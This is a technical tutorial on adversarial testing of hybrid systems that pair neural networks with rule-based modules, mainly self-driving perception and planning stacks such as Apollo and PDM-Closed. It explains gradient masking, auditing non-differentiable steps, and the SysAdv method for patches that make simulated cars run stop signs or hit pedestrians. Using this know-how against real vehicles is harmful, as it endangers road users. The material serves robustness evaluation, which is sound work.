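# Attacking hybrid systems that combine learned components with non-differentiable rule-based modules

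## What a hybrid system is and why attacks on it need a gradient

A hybrid system is software whose output depends on at least one learned component and at least one rule-based module. The learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data. The rule-based module is code written by people, such as a threshold, a tracker that links detections from one video frame to the next, a planner, or a safety check. Self-driving cars are the best studied case. In a typical design, a network interprets the sensor readings and ordinary code decides how the car responds.

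Security researchers attack neural networks mainly by following a gradient, which indicates how to change the input so that the network makes a mistake. Rule-based modules often block this gradient. So when an attack on a hybrid system fails, the system may have withstood it, or the attack may have had no gradient to follow.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. The best known is an altered photograph of a panda, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces in its review of the field. The image classifier GoogLeNet recognised the panda in the original photograph. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint computed pattern, the classifier labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, though a person would see no difference.

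How small the change to an input must be depends on the definition used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel value, so no value may change by more than ε. Other domains need other limits. A malicious program must still do its damage while evading the scanner, but the number of bytes its author changes matters little.

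Robustness in this sense is a worst-case property, so random testing measures it badly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who searches for that input may find it quickly. The attacker's access determines what information the search can use. A white-box attacker has the code and the weights (the numbers set by training), while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs for inputs they choose.

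### What the gradient supplies

Attackers usually express their aim as a loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes when each number in the input alone changes slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. To find all the rates by trial, an attacker would have to run the network once per number. If the network is differentiable, one backward pass computes the whole list and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

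Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this list into an attack. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the algorithm has three lines:

1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
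3. Pull the result back inside the budget wherever it has left it, and return to line 2 until the loss stops rising.

Each step computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))), where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π pulls the result back within the allowed distance of the original input. The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the pattern added to the panda image, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

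PGD owes its reputation to an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of ten images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss. Networks they had trained to resist PGD also resisted a wide range of other attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. However, the conjecture concerns attackers who have a usable gradient, and the supporting experiments used image classifiers that are differentiable from pixels to loss.

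A hybrid system breaks that condition. Write it as a pipeline y = h(f(g(x))), in which g is a rule that prepares the input, f is the learned component and h is a rule that acts on the network's output. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of the whole as a product:

dy/dx = h′(f(g(x))) · f′(g(x)) · g′(x)

The gradient of a pipeline is the product of its components' derivatives, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Suppose g rounds its input down to one decimal place, f multiplies by 3 (standing in for a network), and h raises an alarm when the result exceeds 0.5. At x = 0.16, g gives 0.1 and f gives 0.3, so h raises no alarm. The derivative there is 0 × 3 × 0 = 0. At x = 0.20, f gives 0.6 and h raises the alarm. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.05 can reach that point, but the zero gradient doesn't show which direction to move. Replacing h with the raw score doesn't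 help, because the derivative of g is still zero.

The sign of zero is zero, so line 2 of PGD leaves the input where line 1 put it. A thousand iterations then amount to one random guess, but the test log will still show "PGD, 1,000 steps, no adversarial example found". A random guess might succeed when the input is a single number, but it hardly ever will when the input has 150,528 numbers.

In real pipelines with many inputs and outputs, the factors in the formula are matrices, so a rule can erase the gradient in some directions and leave it in others. If data also bypasses the rule, the gradients along the separate paths add up, and some gradient may survive. A tester therefore has to know how the components of the particular system are connected.

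### Three shapes of hybrid system

Three layouts are common in driving systems: a network with rules before and after it, a learned detector followed by a chain of rules, and a planner in which rules and a learned policy share control.

Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has rules on both sides of its LiDAR network. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and turns their reflections into a cloud of points in space. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe what release 2.0 of the platform did with the cloud:

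- Code used a detailed map to discard irrelevant points, sorted the rest into a grid of vertical columns by rounding their coordinates down, and computed eight features per column, such as the number of points and the greatest height.
- A neural network read the grid and returned several scores for each cell, among them the likelihood that the cell belonged to an object.
- Further code kept the cells that scored above 0.5 and joined them into clusters. It dropped any cluster whose average confidence was 0.1 or less or which held three points or fewer.
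- A box builder and a tracker turned the surviving clusters into obstacles with a size, an identity and a speed.

In the notation above, the gridding is g, the network is f and the clustering is h. The number of points in a column stays the same while a point moves within it, so the derivative of the count is zero almost everywhere. LiDAR perception models other than Apollo's also commonly group points into cells, as *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) notes, and that grouping is non-differentiable too.

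The obstacles then pass to more code. In Apollo, a prediction module forecasts their paths and a planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) builds such a chain for stop signs. A learned detector finds the sign in each camera frame, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position from successive noisy measurements, tracks it. A lane-following planner from Apollo decides where to drive, and two classic control formulas set the speed and steering. The car's motion changes the next camera frame, so the chain forms a loop. Whether the car stops depends on a sequence of detections over several seconds, and missing the sign in a single frame may have no effect.

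The shared-control designs mostly start from PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. PDM-Closed itself contains no learning. It takes the positions and speeds of the surrounding road users as given and assumes that each will keep its present velocity. It then generates fifteen proposals for the car's own path by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways offsets from the centre of the lane. A car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, fills in the acceleration of each proposal:

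dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ a hand-set exponent. The planner simulates four seconds of each of its fifteen proposals, scores the results for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the one with the highest score. If even that path is expected to lead to a collision within two seconds, an emergency brake replaces it. The car-following formula is smooth, but the planner's output can jump when it switches from one proposal to another or to the emergency brake.

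PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly routine scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, which replays recorded traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. But PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored only 42 on rare and awkward situations. In scenes with jaywalkers, it did worse than the plain car-following model that generates its proposals. Later designs add learned parts mainly because of this weakness, and they add them at different places in the pipeline.

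*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) replaces the constant-velocity forecast with a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to predict what other road users might do. For each candidate path, the planner draws two ordinary predictions and eight steered towards a collision with that path. It then chooses between the paths using hand-written costs.

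A learned component can also supply rival proposals. In *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion model generates paths, and the scoring rules of PDM-Closed grade them alongside the rule-based ones. Two thresholds classify the best score from each side as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one side's score is poor, the planner uses the other side, and if both are poor, it uses the learned side. If neither is poor, a small mechanism chooses between them using a running record of each side's past scores. Control also returns to the rule-based side after that side has scored excellent several times in a row. The planner can therefore choose different sides in the same scene, depending on what happened shortly before.

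*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses its learned policy only when all fifteen rule-based proposals score zero, which happens when each would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning (rewarded trial and error) in traffic made up of copies of itself. It doesn't steer directly, because the planner first simulates its top-ranked actions for one second and uses rules to score the outcomes. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes with car-following traffic, the combination scored 48.5, the learned policy alone 46.7 and PDM-Closed 24.0. On randomly drawn scenes, the combination scored 65.8, the learned policy alone 58.8 and PDM-Closed 63.7.

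If a design executes only the highest-scoring proposal, a manipulated proposal that ranks second has no effect on the car. An attacker who wants the reserve policy of Distelzweig and colleagues to control the car must first reduce fifteen separate scores to zero.

### Component-level and system-level success

An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes the learned component err, and at the system level when it makes the whole system do something harmful, such as running a stop sign. An attack can succeed at the first level without succeeding at the second. Wang and colleagues tested this for five published combinations of attack and detector, all of which used a printed pattern to hide a stop sign from the detector. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each detector still found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they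 discarded detections at random to match the measured rates. The attacks fooled the detectors in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker locked on to the sign while the car could still stop in time. If misses are independent across frames, the chance of missing the sign in five consecutive frames is 0.096⁵, or about eight in a million.

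However, the simulation assumes that misses are independent. On a real road, glare or a bad angle could cause several misses in a row, which would help the attacker. Even with no violations in thirty runs, any one attack could have a true violation rate of nearly 10%. The attacks tested were also designed without considering the rest of the car. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them to account for braking distance and the downstream modules, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

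PDM-Hybrid, a hybrid planner from Dauner and colleagues, uses a network to correct the path of PDM-Closed, but only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it would without the network. An attacker could corrupt every correction in a plan without changing the steering.

Even without an attack, a component's accuracy can be a poor guide to how the car drives. In the same study, a learned forecaster scored 86 for predicting the path a human driver took, but about 50 when it drove the car in simulation. The old car-following model scored 38 for prediction and about 76 for driving.

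### What a tester must fix first

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because without it, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Each of these three parts needs more detail for a hybrid system than for a classifier alone.

The attacks differ in what the attacker can change. Wang and colleagues allowed any change to the pixels inside a patch on the sign, and none outside it. Cao and colleagues let the attacker reshape a solid object. The LiDAR points cannot move independently in this attack, because each must lie where a laser beam meets the object's surface. Neither attack is possible when planners are tested in nuPlan, because the simulator gives the planner the true position of every object, so the attacker can change only how other road users behave. Zhao and Soatto staged scenes with jaywalkers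 and drivers who ran red lights. PDM-Closed's score fell to 66.2 on these scenes, while their own planner scored 86.6.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the design, because designs rarely stay secret and a system that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the black-box ones. Yet almost all the system-level attacks surveyed in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used no prior knowledge of the system. Such attacks reveal real weaknesses when they succeed, but their failures don't show whether a better-informed attacker would succeed. Testing a hybrid system with white-box attacks alone can also be misleading, because a white-box attack that follows an uninformative gradient can easily do worse than a black-box one, even though the best possible white-box attack would not. It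 helps to record what the attacker knows about each module, because a vehicle may combine a public network with private thresholds.

The last entry is the outcome that counts as harm. Wang and colleagues counted a violation whenever the car passed the stop line. To measure that, they had to specify the software downstream of the detector, the physical properties of the car, such as its braking distance, and the driving scenario, including its speed limit and traffic rules. Distelzweig and colleagues give a run a score of zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal. A car that halts for no reason fails by this standard but not by the stop-line standard. The tester has to choose which outcome counts as harm before the attack begins, because a rule that brakes when in doubt defends against an attacker who wants a crash but helps one who wants to block the road.

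## Finding where the gradient stops

Before attacking a hybrid system, a tester needs to know which of its operations pass a gradient. To find out, the tester lists every operation between what the attacker can change and the harmful action, and records how each operation's derivative behaves.

The list often has to start before the network's input. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the attacker changes an object's shape, so the list begins with the object's surface and includes the laser beams. The audit should also record any data that bypasses a step. Apollo's clustering code reads the point cloud directly as well as the network's scores, so an object that returns three points or fewer disappears regardless of the scores. A tester who looks only at the network would miss this.

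A module's name doesn't reliably show whether it blocks the gradient. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) examined four driving planners that score a set of candidate paths and follow the one with the highest score. In two of them, a neural network scores each path for collisions and for staying on the road, so the gradient passes through these scores even though they sound like the rule-based scoring in PDM-Closed. The gradient stops at the final choice of the highest score, and no safety filter follows. The Kalman filter that tracks the stop sign in the test by Wang and colleagues is hand-written code, but its estimate is a weighted sum of a forecast and a new measurement, so the gradient passes through as long as the filter keeps tracking the same sign.

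### Steps with a zero derivative

Thresholding and counting behave like the rounding step in the earlier three-part example. Their derivative is zero except where the output changes, and an attack almost never lands exactly on one of those points.

Software can hide the point where the gradient stops. In PyTorch, for example, rounding returns a gradient of zero without any warning. A tester gets a more useful signal from comparing a score with a threshold. The comparison returns a true-or-false value, which has no gradient, so the attack usually stops with an error message.

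### Steps that jump

Other steps choose between alternatives. Examples are an if-then branch, the matching of new detections to existing tracks, and argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. While the choice stays the same, the gradient through the chosen alternative may be accurate and well above zero. But it contains no information about how to change the choice, and the harmful behaviour may depend on changing it.

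In object detection, non-maximum suppression is a common step that blocks part of the gradient. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one stop sign. The suppression step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the boxes that overlap it, so the gradient passes only through the box it keeps. If the attacker pushes that box's score down, one of the deleted boxes takes its place and the detector still finds the sign.

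Three of the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues studied choose from fixed lists of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths. The planned path stays the same until another path scores higher, and then the plan switches to that path all at once. The scores change smoothly, so the attacker can try to narrow the score gap between the leading path and a harmful one.

### Gradients that mislead

Some steps are differentiable, and the software returns a gradient for them, but following it doesn't lead to a harmful input. One cause is saturation, where a function flattens for extreme inputs. For example, a steering command that has reached its maximum angle no longer responds to changes in the planned path.

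Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found saturation in undefended classifiers. They trained the classifiers to distinguish filled from empty bubbles on United States ballot papers, then ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a small convolutional network, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles. It was zero for all 1,000 bubbles with ResNet-20, a larger network, and for none with a linear classifier.

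The cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. These networks end in a softmax, which turns two raw scores into two confidences, p = (p₁, p₂), that add up to 1. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the raw scores is p − y, where y is the correct answer, such as (1, 0). When the network is very confident in that answer, p₂ is tiny but positive, so the true gradient is tiny but not zero. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the winning raw score leads by a little over 100, the computer stores p as exactly (1, 0), and p − y becomes (0, 0). PGD can follow the signs of a gradient as small as 10⁻²⁰, but a zero gradient has no sign to follow. For the empty bubbles, the small network's confidence in the losing answer averaged about 10⁻²¹, and the gradient at the first step was never zero.

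The result also depended on the training data. When Mahmood and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on a set that included borderline marks, the number of zero gradients at the first step fell from 1,000 to 179. A tester should therefore repeat this part of the audit whenever the developers retrain a network.

Long loops cause a different problem, because they can make the gradient too small or too large to give the attacker a reliable step. Many planners and solvers improve an answer by repeating a small correction, and the gradient through the loop is a product with one factor for each repetition. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000.

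A gradient of ordinary size can also be useless. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of an image-compression defence with random noise, and the defence appeared about equally robust, which suggests that its real gradient had given the attack no useful information. A check in *DRIFT* (2025) can expose wrong gradients. It moves the input slightly in a random direction, measures how the loss changes, and compares that with the change the gradient predicts. But passing this check doesn't show that a threshold's gradient is useful, because a small movement usually leaves the threshold's output unchanged and the gradient correctly predicts no change.

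The choice of loss can also misdirect an attack. Bouzidi and colleagues compared the gradient of an existing attack, which maximises a planner's training error, with the gradient of a loss representing a collision. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged −0.02 and −0.07 on two recorded drives, compared with 0.35 and 0.50 for their own attack. They designed the collision loss themselves, which may favour their attack. Still, the existing attack followed a valid gradient of its own loss, and that direction was almost unrelated to causing a collision.

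### Gradients out of reach

Sometimes the derivative exists but the tester can't compute it. The code may run outside the learning framework, for instance in a simulator, or the computation may need too much memory.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced both problems in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. Their system, REIN-EAD, moves a camera to defend face and object recognition against adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to fool a network. After each view, the system updates its judgement and chooses the next viewpoint. A patch can therefore affect the result by changing both the images the system receives and the viewpoints it chooses.

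To follow the gradient through the whole process, the computer has to store the intermediate results of every view until the backward pass reaches them, which took nearly 90 GB of memory for four views. Yang and colleagues then used gradient checkpointing, which discards many of these results and recomputes them when needed. This let them attack a four-step version of the system on a single RTX 3090 Ti graphics card, but they could not extend the attack to REIN-EAD's 16 steps.

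The REIN-EAD figures therefore include no attack on the whole pipeline. In the face-recognition tests, the strongest attack the researchers could run succeeded in 7.37% of attempts to impersonate someone and 14.43% of attempts to avoid recognition. If memory grows in proportion to the number of views, 16 views would need about 360 GB without checkpointing. A server with several large graphics cards has that much, so another tester might be able to run an attack on the whole pipeline.

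The full gradient might not have helped. On EAD, the earlier four-step system, attacks using it succeeded in 7.29% of impersonation attempts and 15.79% of attempts to avoid recognition. An approximation that averaged over random camera movements did better, at 8.33% and 22.11%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the full gradient had vanished or exploded. But they tested 100 pairs of faces, so the differences amount to about one pair for impersonation and six for avoiding recognition.

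In one set of object-recognition tests, the rendering software could compute derivatives for an object's surface pattern but not for the camera's movements. Its gradient therefore accounts for what the camera sees but not for where it looks next. Because the gradient isn't zero, the tester gets no warning that part of it is missing.

### The audit applied to Apollo

The table below goes through Apollo 2.0's LiDAR pipeline, as Cao and colleagues describe it, for an attacker who controls an object's shape.

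| Operation | What its derivative does |
|---|---|
| Laser beams hit the object and return points | Out of reach, because the sensor is hardware |
| A map filter discards irrelevant points | Jumps when a point crosses the filter's boundary |
| Code rounds coordinates to sort points into columns, and counts them | Zero |
| Code records the height of the highest point in each column | One for that point's height, zero for its sideways position |
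| The network scores each cell | Usable |
| Code keeps the cells that score above 0.5 | Zero |
| Code joins cells into clusters | Jumps when a cell joins or leaves a cluster |
| Code drops clusters with low confidence or too few points | Zero |
| Code fits a box to the points in each cluster | Usable while the cluster stays the same |
| A tracker links objects across frames | Jumps when a link changes |

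The box-fitting step reads the points directly, so the size of the final obstacle can have a nonzero gradient with respect to the points. That gradient shows how to resize the box, but not how to make it disappear, which is what an attacker who wants to hide the object needs to know. A tester who computed only that gradient might mistakenly conclude that the whole pipeline is differentiable.

### A toy system

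A system with two inputs is small enough to check by hand, and later sections reuse it. A detector reads the values x₁ and x₂ and computes a score:

s = sigmoid(2·x₁ − x₂)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value s between 0 and 1. The car brakes if s ≥ 0.5, and the attacker wants to stop it from braking.

At x = (1, 0.5), the score s is about 0.82 and the car brakes. In the audit of this system, the detector has a usable gradient of s(1 − s)·(2, −1), or about (0.30, −0.15). The derivative of the threshold is zero, so the gradient of the car's speed with respect to x is also zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point.

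Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.6. The point (0.4, 1.1) is then allowed, and its score is about 0.43, so the car doesn't brake. All the harmful points lie in a triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs. The triangle's short sides are 0.15 and 0.3, so its area is 0.0225, while the square's area is 1.44. Uniform random sampling therefore finds a harmful point once in 64 tries on average.

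Each random start of PGD is one such try, so 100 restarts have a 79% chance of succeeding on this system. With more inputs, that chance falls almost to zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were each the average of 50 sensor readings, and the attacker could change every reading by up to 0.6. The attacker could still produce x = (0.4, 1.1) by shifting all the readings in each group by the same amount. But independent random changes mostly cancel out in an average, so a random sample would have less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of being harmful.

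### Gradient masking

With a smaller budget of ε = 0.4, the toy system is safe. The lowest score the attacker can reach is about 0.57, so the car always brakes. With ε = 0.6, the system is unsafe, but unless PGD happens to start in the harmful corner, it fails to find an attack, just as it does with ε = 0.4.

The result for ε = 0.6 is an example of gradient masking, in which a system looks robust because its gradients are useless, even though harmful inputs exist within the budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking can make gradient-based attacks fail without shrinking the set of harmful inputs.

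Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the way a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the system uses random numbers. A single run then gives a poor estimate of the true gradient.
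- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that runs a network many times.

Thresholds, argmax and the rounding in the ballot classifiers shatter the gradient. Long loops can make it vanish or explode. Stochastic gradients need an extra mark in the audit, because a step can be both differentiable and random. For example, Zhao and Soatto's planner draws ten random predictions for each candidate path, so the same scene can give different gradients on different runs.

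Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences against adversarial examples they studied relied on obfuscated gradients. The masking came from the design of the defences, whether or not their creators intended it. Hybrid systems shatter gradients by accident. Apollo rounds coordinates because its network needs a grid, and a car needs a threshold to decide whether to brake. Mahmood and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all earlier cases of gradient masking came from defences. Apollo's zero gradients, which Cao and colleagues had described six years earlier, are arguably an exception.

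Accidental masking is easy to overlook. Unlike a defence, a rounding step comes with no claim of robustness for others to test, so a tester may not suspect it when an attack fails. Rounding may also provide some real protection, since it removes any change too small to move a point into another cell.

### Matching steps to remedies

The tester can leave out a non-differentiable step and attack the learned component alone. BPDA keeps the real step on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth substitute on the backward pass. A relaxation replaces the step with a hand-written smooth version on both passes. A surrogate is a differentiable model trained to imitate part or all of the system. A gradient-free attack only runs the system and compares outputs.

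Some of these remedies also help when a gradient exists. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can provide a more useful gradient even for a differentiable network. A pipeline with several kinds of step usually needs several remedies, and using more than one attack is safer. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates a classifier with a partly discrete layer by attacking two smooth substitutes and also running a gradient-free attack. It reports robustness as the lowest accuracy under any attack in the set.

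| What the derivative does | Typical steps | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| Zero almost everywhere | Threshold, rounding, counting points in a cell | Leave out a final threshold and attack the score before it; use BPDA or a relaxation for steps before the network |
| Undefined, or jumps | Argmax, non-maximum suppression, track matching, if-then branches | Relax the choice into a weighted average of the options; use a gradient-free attack if there are many branches |
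| Exists but misleads | Saturated functions, iterative solvers, long loops | Compute the loss before the saturated function; use BPDA with a simpler substitute; compare with a gradient-free attack |
| Exists but is out of reach | Hardware, simulators, code outside the framework, computations too large for memory | Train a surrogate; use a gradient-free attack; try gradient checkpointing if memory is the only obstacle |
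| Changes from run to run | Planners that sample predictions, randomised preprocessing | Average the gradient over many runs, together with any remedy above that the step also needs |

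## Leaving the rule-based step out and attacking the learned part alone

The easiest way to deal with a non-differentiable step is to ignore it while searching for an attack. The tester finds the last output that still has a usable gradient and attacks it as if it were the system's final output. The tester then runs the resulting input through the complete system, with every rule in place, because the search alone only measures success against the component.

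In the toy system, the attacker leaves out the braking threshold and attacks only the detector's score. Starting from x = (1, 0.5), the attacker moves against the score's gradient, reducing x₁ and increasing x₂. One signed step of the full budget, 0.6, reaches the harmful point (0.4, 1.1). The score falls from 0.82 to 0.43, and with the real threshold restored, the car doesn't brake. This attack takes one backward pass, while random sampling needs 64 tries on average.

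The method suits rules that come after the learned component. A rule in front of the network is harder to leave out. If a tester ignores Apollo's gridding code and alters the column features directly, the attack may require a combination of point counts and heights that no solid object could produce. The tester still has to find an object whose features come close.

### The assumption behind the cut

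Leaving out the rule-based step assumes that a worse component output means a worse system output. This holds for a single threshold, because lowering the score never makes the car start braking, but it fails for many other rules.

Suppose the toy car also brakes whenever s drops by more than 0.3 between frames, since a sudden drop may mean that a sensor has failed. The scene doesn't change, so without an attack the score stays at 0.82. The one-step attack lowers it by 0.39 in one frame, so the car brakes. No one-frame attack can succeed, whatever its budget, because a score of 0.5 or more triggers the threshold and a score below about 0.52 triggers the new rule.

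An attack spread over two frames does succeed. The attacker shifts each input by about 0.34 in the first frame and by the full 0.6 in the second, so the score falls from 0.82 to 0.62 to 0.43, and neither drop exceeds 0.3. The car still brakes in the first frame, because 0.62 is above the threshold, and stops braking in the second. Any first-frame score between about 0.52 and 0.73 would have worked, so the attacker needs to know that the rule exists but doesn't need to hit a precise score.

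A stronger attack on the detector can do worse. With a budget of 1, a full signed step lowers the score to 0.18, a total fall of 0.64. This exceeds the 0.6 allowed over two frames, so the car brakes. A tester who ranked attacks by how far they lowered the score would rank this one above the attack that stops at 0.43, which works. The detector's gradient still gives the right direction for each input, but the attacker has to read the rule to get the timing.

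### Stop signs that detectors missed and the car obeyed

The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues shows the same failure in a realistic pipeline. They tested three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, each of which optimises a pattern against a detector alone. They targeted versions 2, 3 and 5 of YOLO, a family of fast one-pass object detectors, and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

None of the original teams could supply source code, so Wang and colleagues reimplemented RP₂ and FTE and printed sign images shared by the inventors of SIB. Their RP₂ fooled its detector 61.0% of the time within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original publication, so its failure is probably not due to a poor reimplementation. The test of SIB against Faster R-CNN is weaker. SIB hid the sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and in none closer than that, perhaps because the detector had different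 weights from the one SIB was built for.

Wang and colleagues based each detection rate on at least 400 video frames, then used the rates in SVL, a driving simulator. After the tracker and Apollo's planner, the simulated car used a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot and a standard steering controller called Stanley. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign.

The highest component-level success rate, 71.2% for RP₂ against YOLO v2, overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 missed every sign beyond 20 metres even when the sign was unaltered. The published rates for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, give a miss rate of 66.4%. The attack therefore added about five percentage points, all within the last 10 metres. A car at 25 miles per hour needs about that distance to stop, so the extra misses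 came too late to keep it from stopping at the sign.

The other attacks failed because the tracker started tracking the sign while the car could still stop. A tracker of this kind starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses thresholds of three detections and five misses. A research tracker that Wang and colleagues also tried uses four and 40. The attacks hid the sign well at long range, where the car did not yet need to brake, but poorly at the distances where a track forms.

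How hard the car can brake also affects the result. At 35 miles per hour, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6.0 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² the car ran the sign in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance, v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a, from about 20 metres to about 36. The car then has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack worked better. FTE hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres but in only 12% of frames between 20 and 25.

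Attacks designed for a detector alone can also harm the whole system. Wang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. With the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average across three detectors and three speeds.

### How SysAdv chose a better target

The redesigned attack, SysAdv, changes which images the pattern is optimised on. Earlier attacks drew the size of the sign in the image uniformly from a chosen range. A moving car doesn't produce sizes in equal numbers. A sign of real width L at distance D has an image size of s = L·f/D, where f is the camera's focal length. At a constant speed v and a frame rate η, the number of frames recorded per unit of size is

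η · L · f / (v · s²)

A sign appears at twice a given size in only a quarter as many frames, because it grows quickly in the image only when the car is close. SysAdv samples each size s with a probability proportional to 1/s².

SysAdv also limits the range of distances for which the pattern is optimised. The range runs from the distance at which the detector begins to find an ordinary sign down to the braking distance, since a detection any closer comes too late for the car to stop. Optimisation is easier because the pattern no longer has to work at every distance. For RP₂, the share of misses within this range rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

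Together, the two changes raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average. The new size distribution alone produced only 20% and the new range alone 28%, so the combined effect was greater than their sum. This happens because a partly successful attack usually leaves the tracker enough detections to maintain the track. The results varied widely. At 25 miles per hour, RP₂ caused violations in every run, while FTE against YOLO v5 caused none until the researchers added a term that smooths the pattern, and then in only 10% of runs. Against pedestrians, SysAdv raised the average collision rate from 47% to 82%.

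The average for stop signs covers six combinations of attack, detector and speed. Wang and colleagues say they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, and they left out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour. But their first experiment lists no violations with an unaltered sign at those speeds, so those cases appear to meet the criterion. This inconsistency makes the zeros for YOLO v2 at the higher speeds less reliable than the other results.

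SysAdv still leaves out the tracker, the planner and the controllers when it computes a gradient. It takes only a pair of distances from them. For this pipeline, the tester only needed to work out which component errors the rules would propagate, not to differentiate the rules.

### Counting misses in a row

High miss rates can have little effect on a tracker. Suppose a tracker deletes a sign after ten misses in a row and the detector misses each frame with probability 0.7. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses any given ten consecutive frames is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028.

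The attacker has more than one chance to cause ten misses in a row. Over 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second, the probability of at least one such run is about 26%. Even then, the attack may fail, because a later run of detections can start a new track before the car reaches its braking distance.

Real frames aren't independent, because two images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. At the extreme, if all ten frames always had the same result, the probability of ten misses would be 0.7 instead of 0.028. Assuming independence therefore understates the danger to an existing track. The simulation by Wang and colleagues has the same bias.

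Before a track exists, correlation between frames hurts the attacker. Suppose the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track. If frames are independent and the detection rate is 0.3, the probability of detecting the sign in four given consecutive frames is 0.3⁴, or 0.008. Over 40 frames, the probability of at least one such run is about 20%, so the tracker usually never registers the sign. Correlation lengthens runs of detections as well as runs of misses, so a track is more likely to start. A tester should therefore measure run lengths in real video instead of multiplying an average rate.

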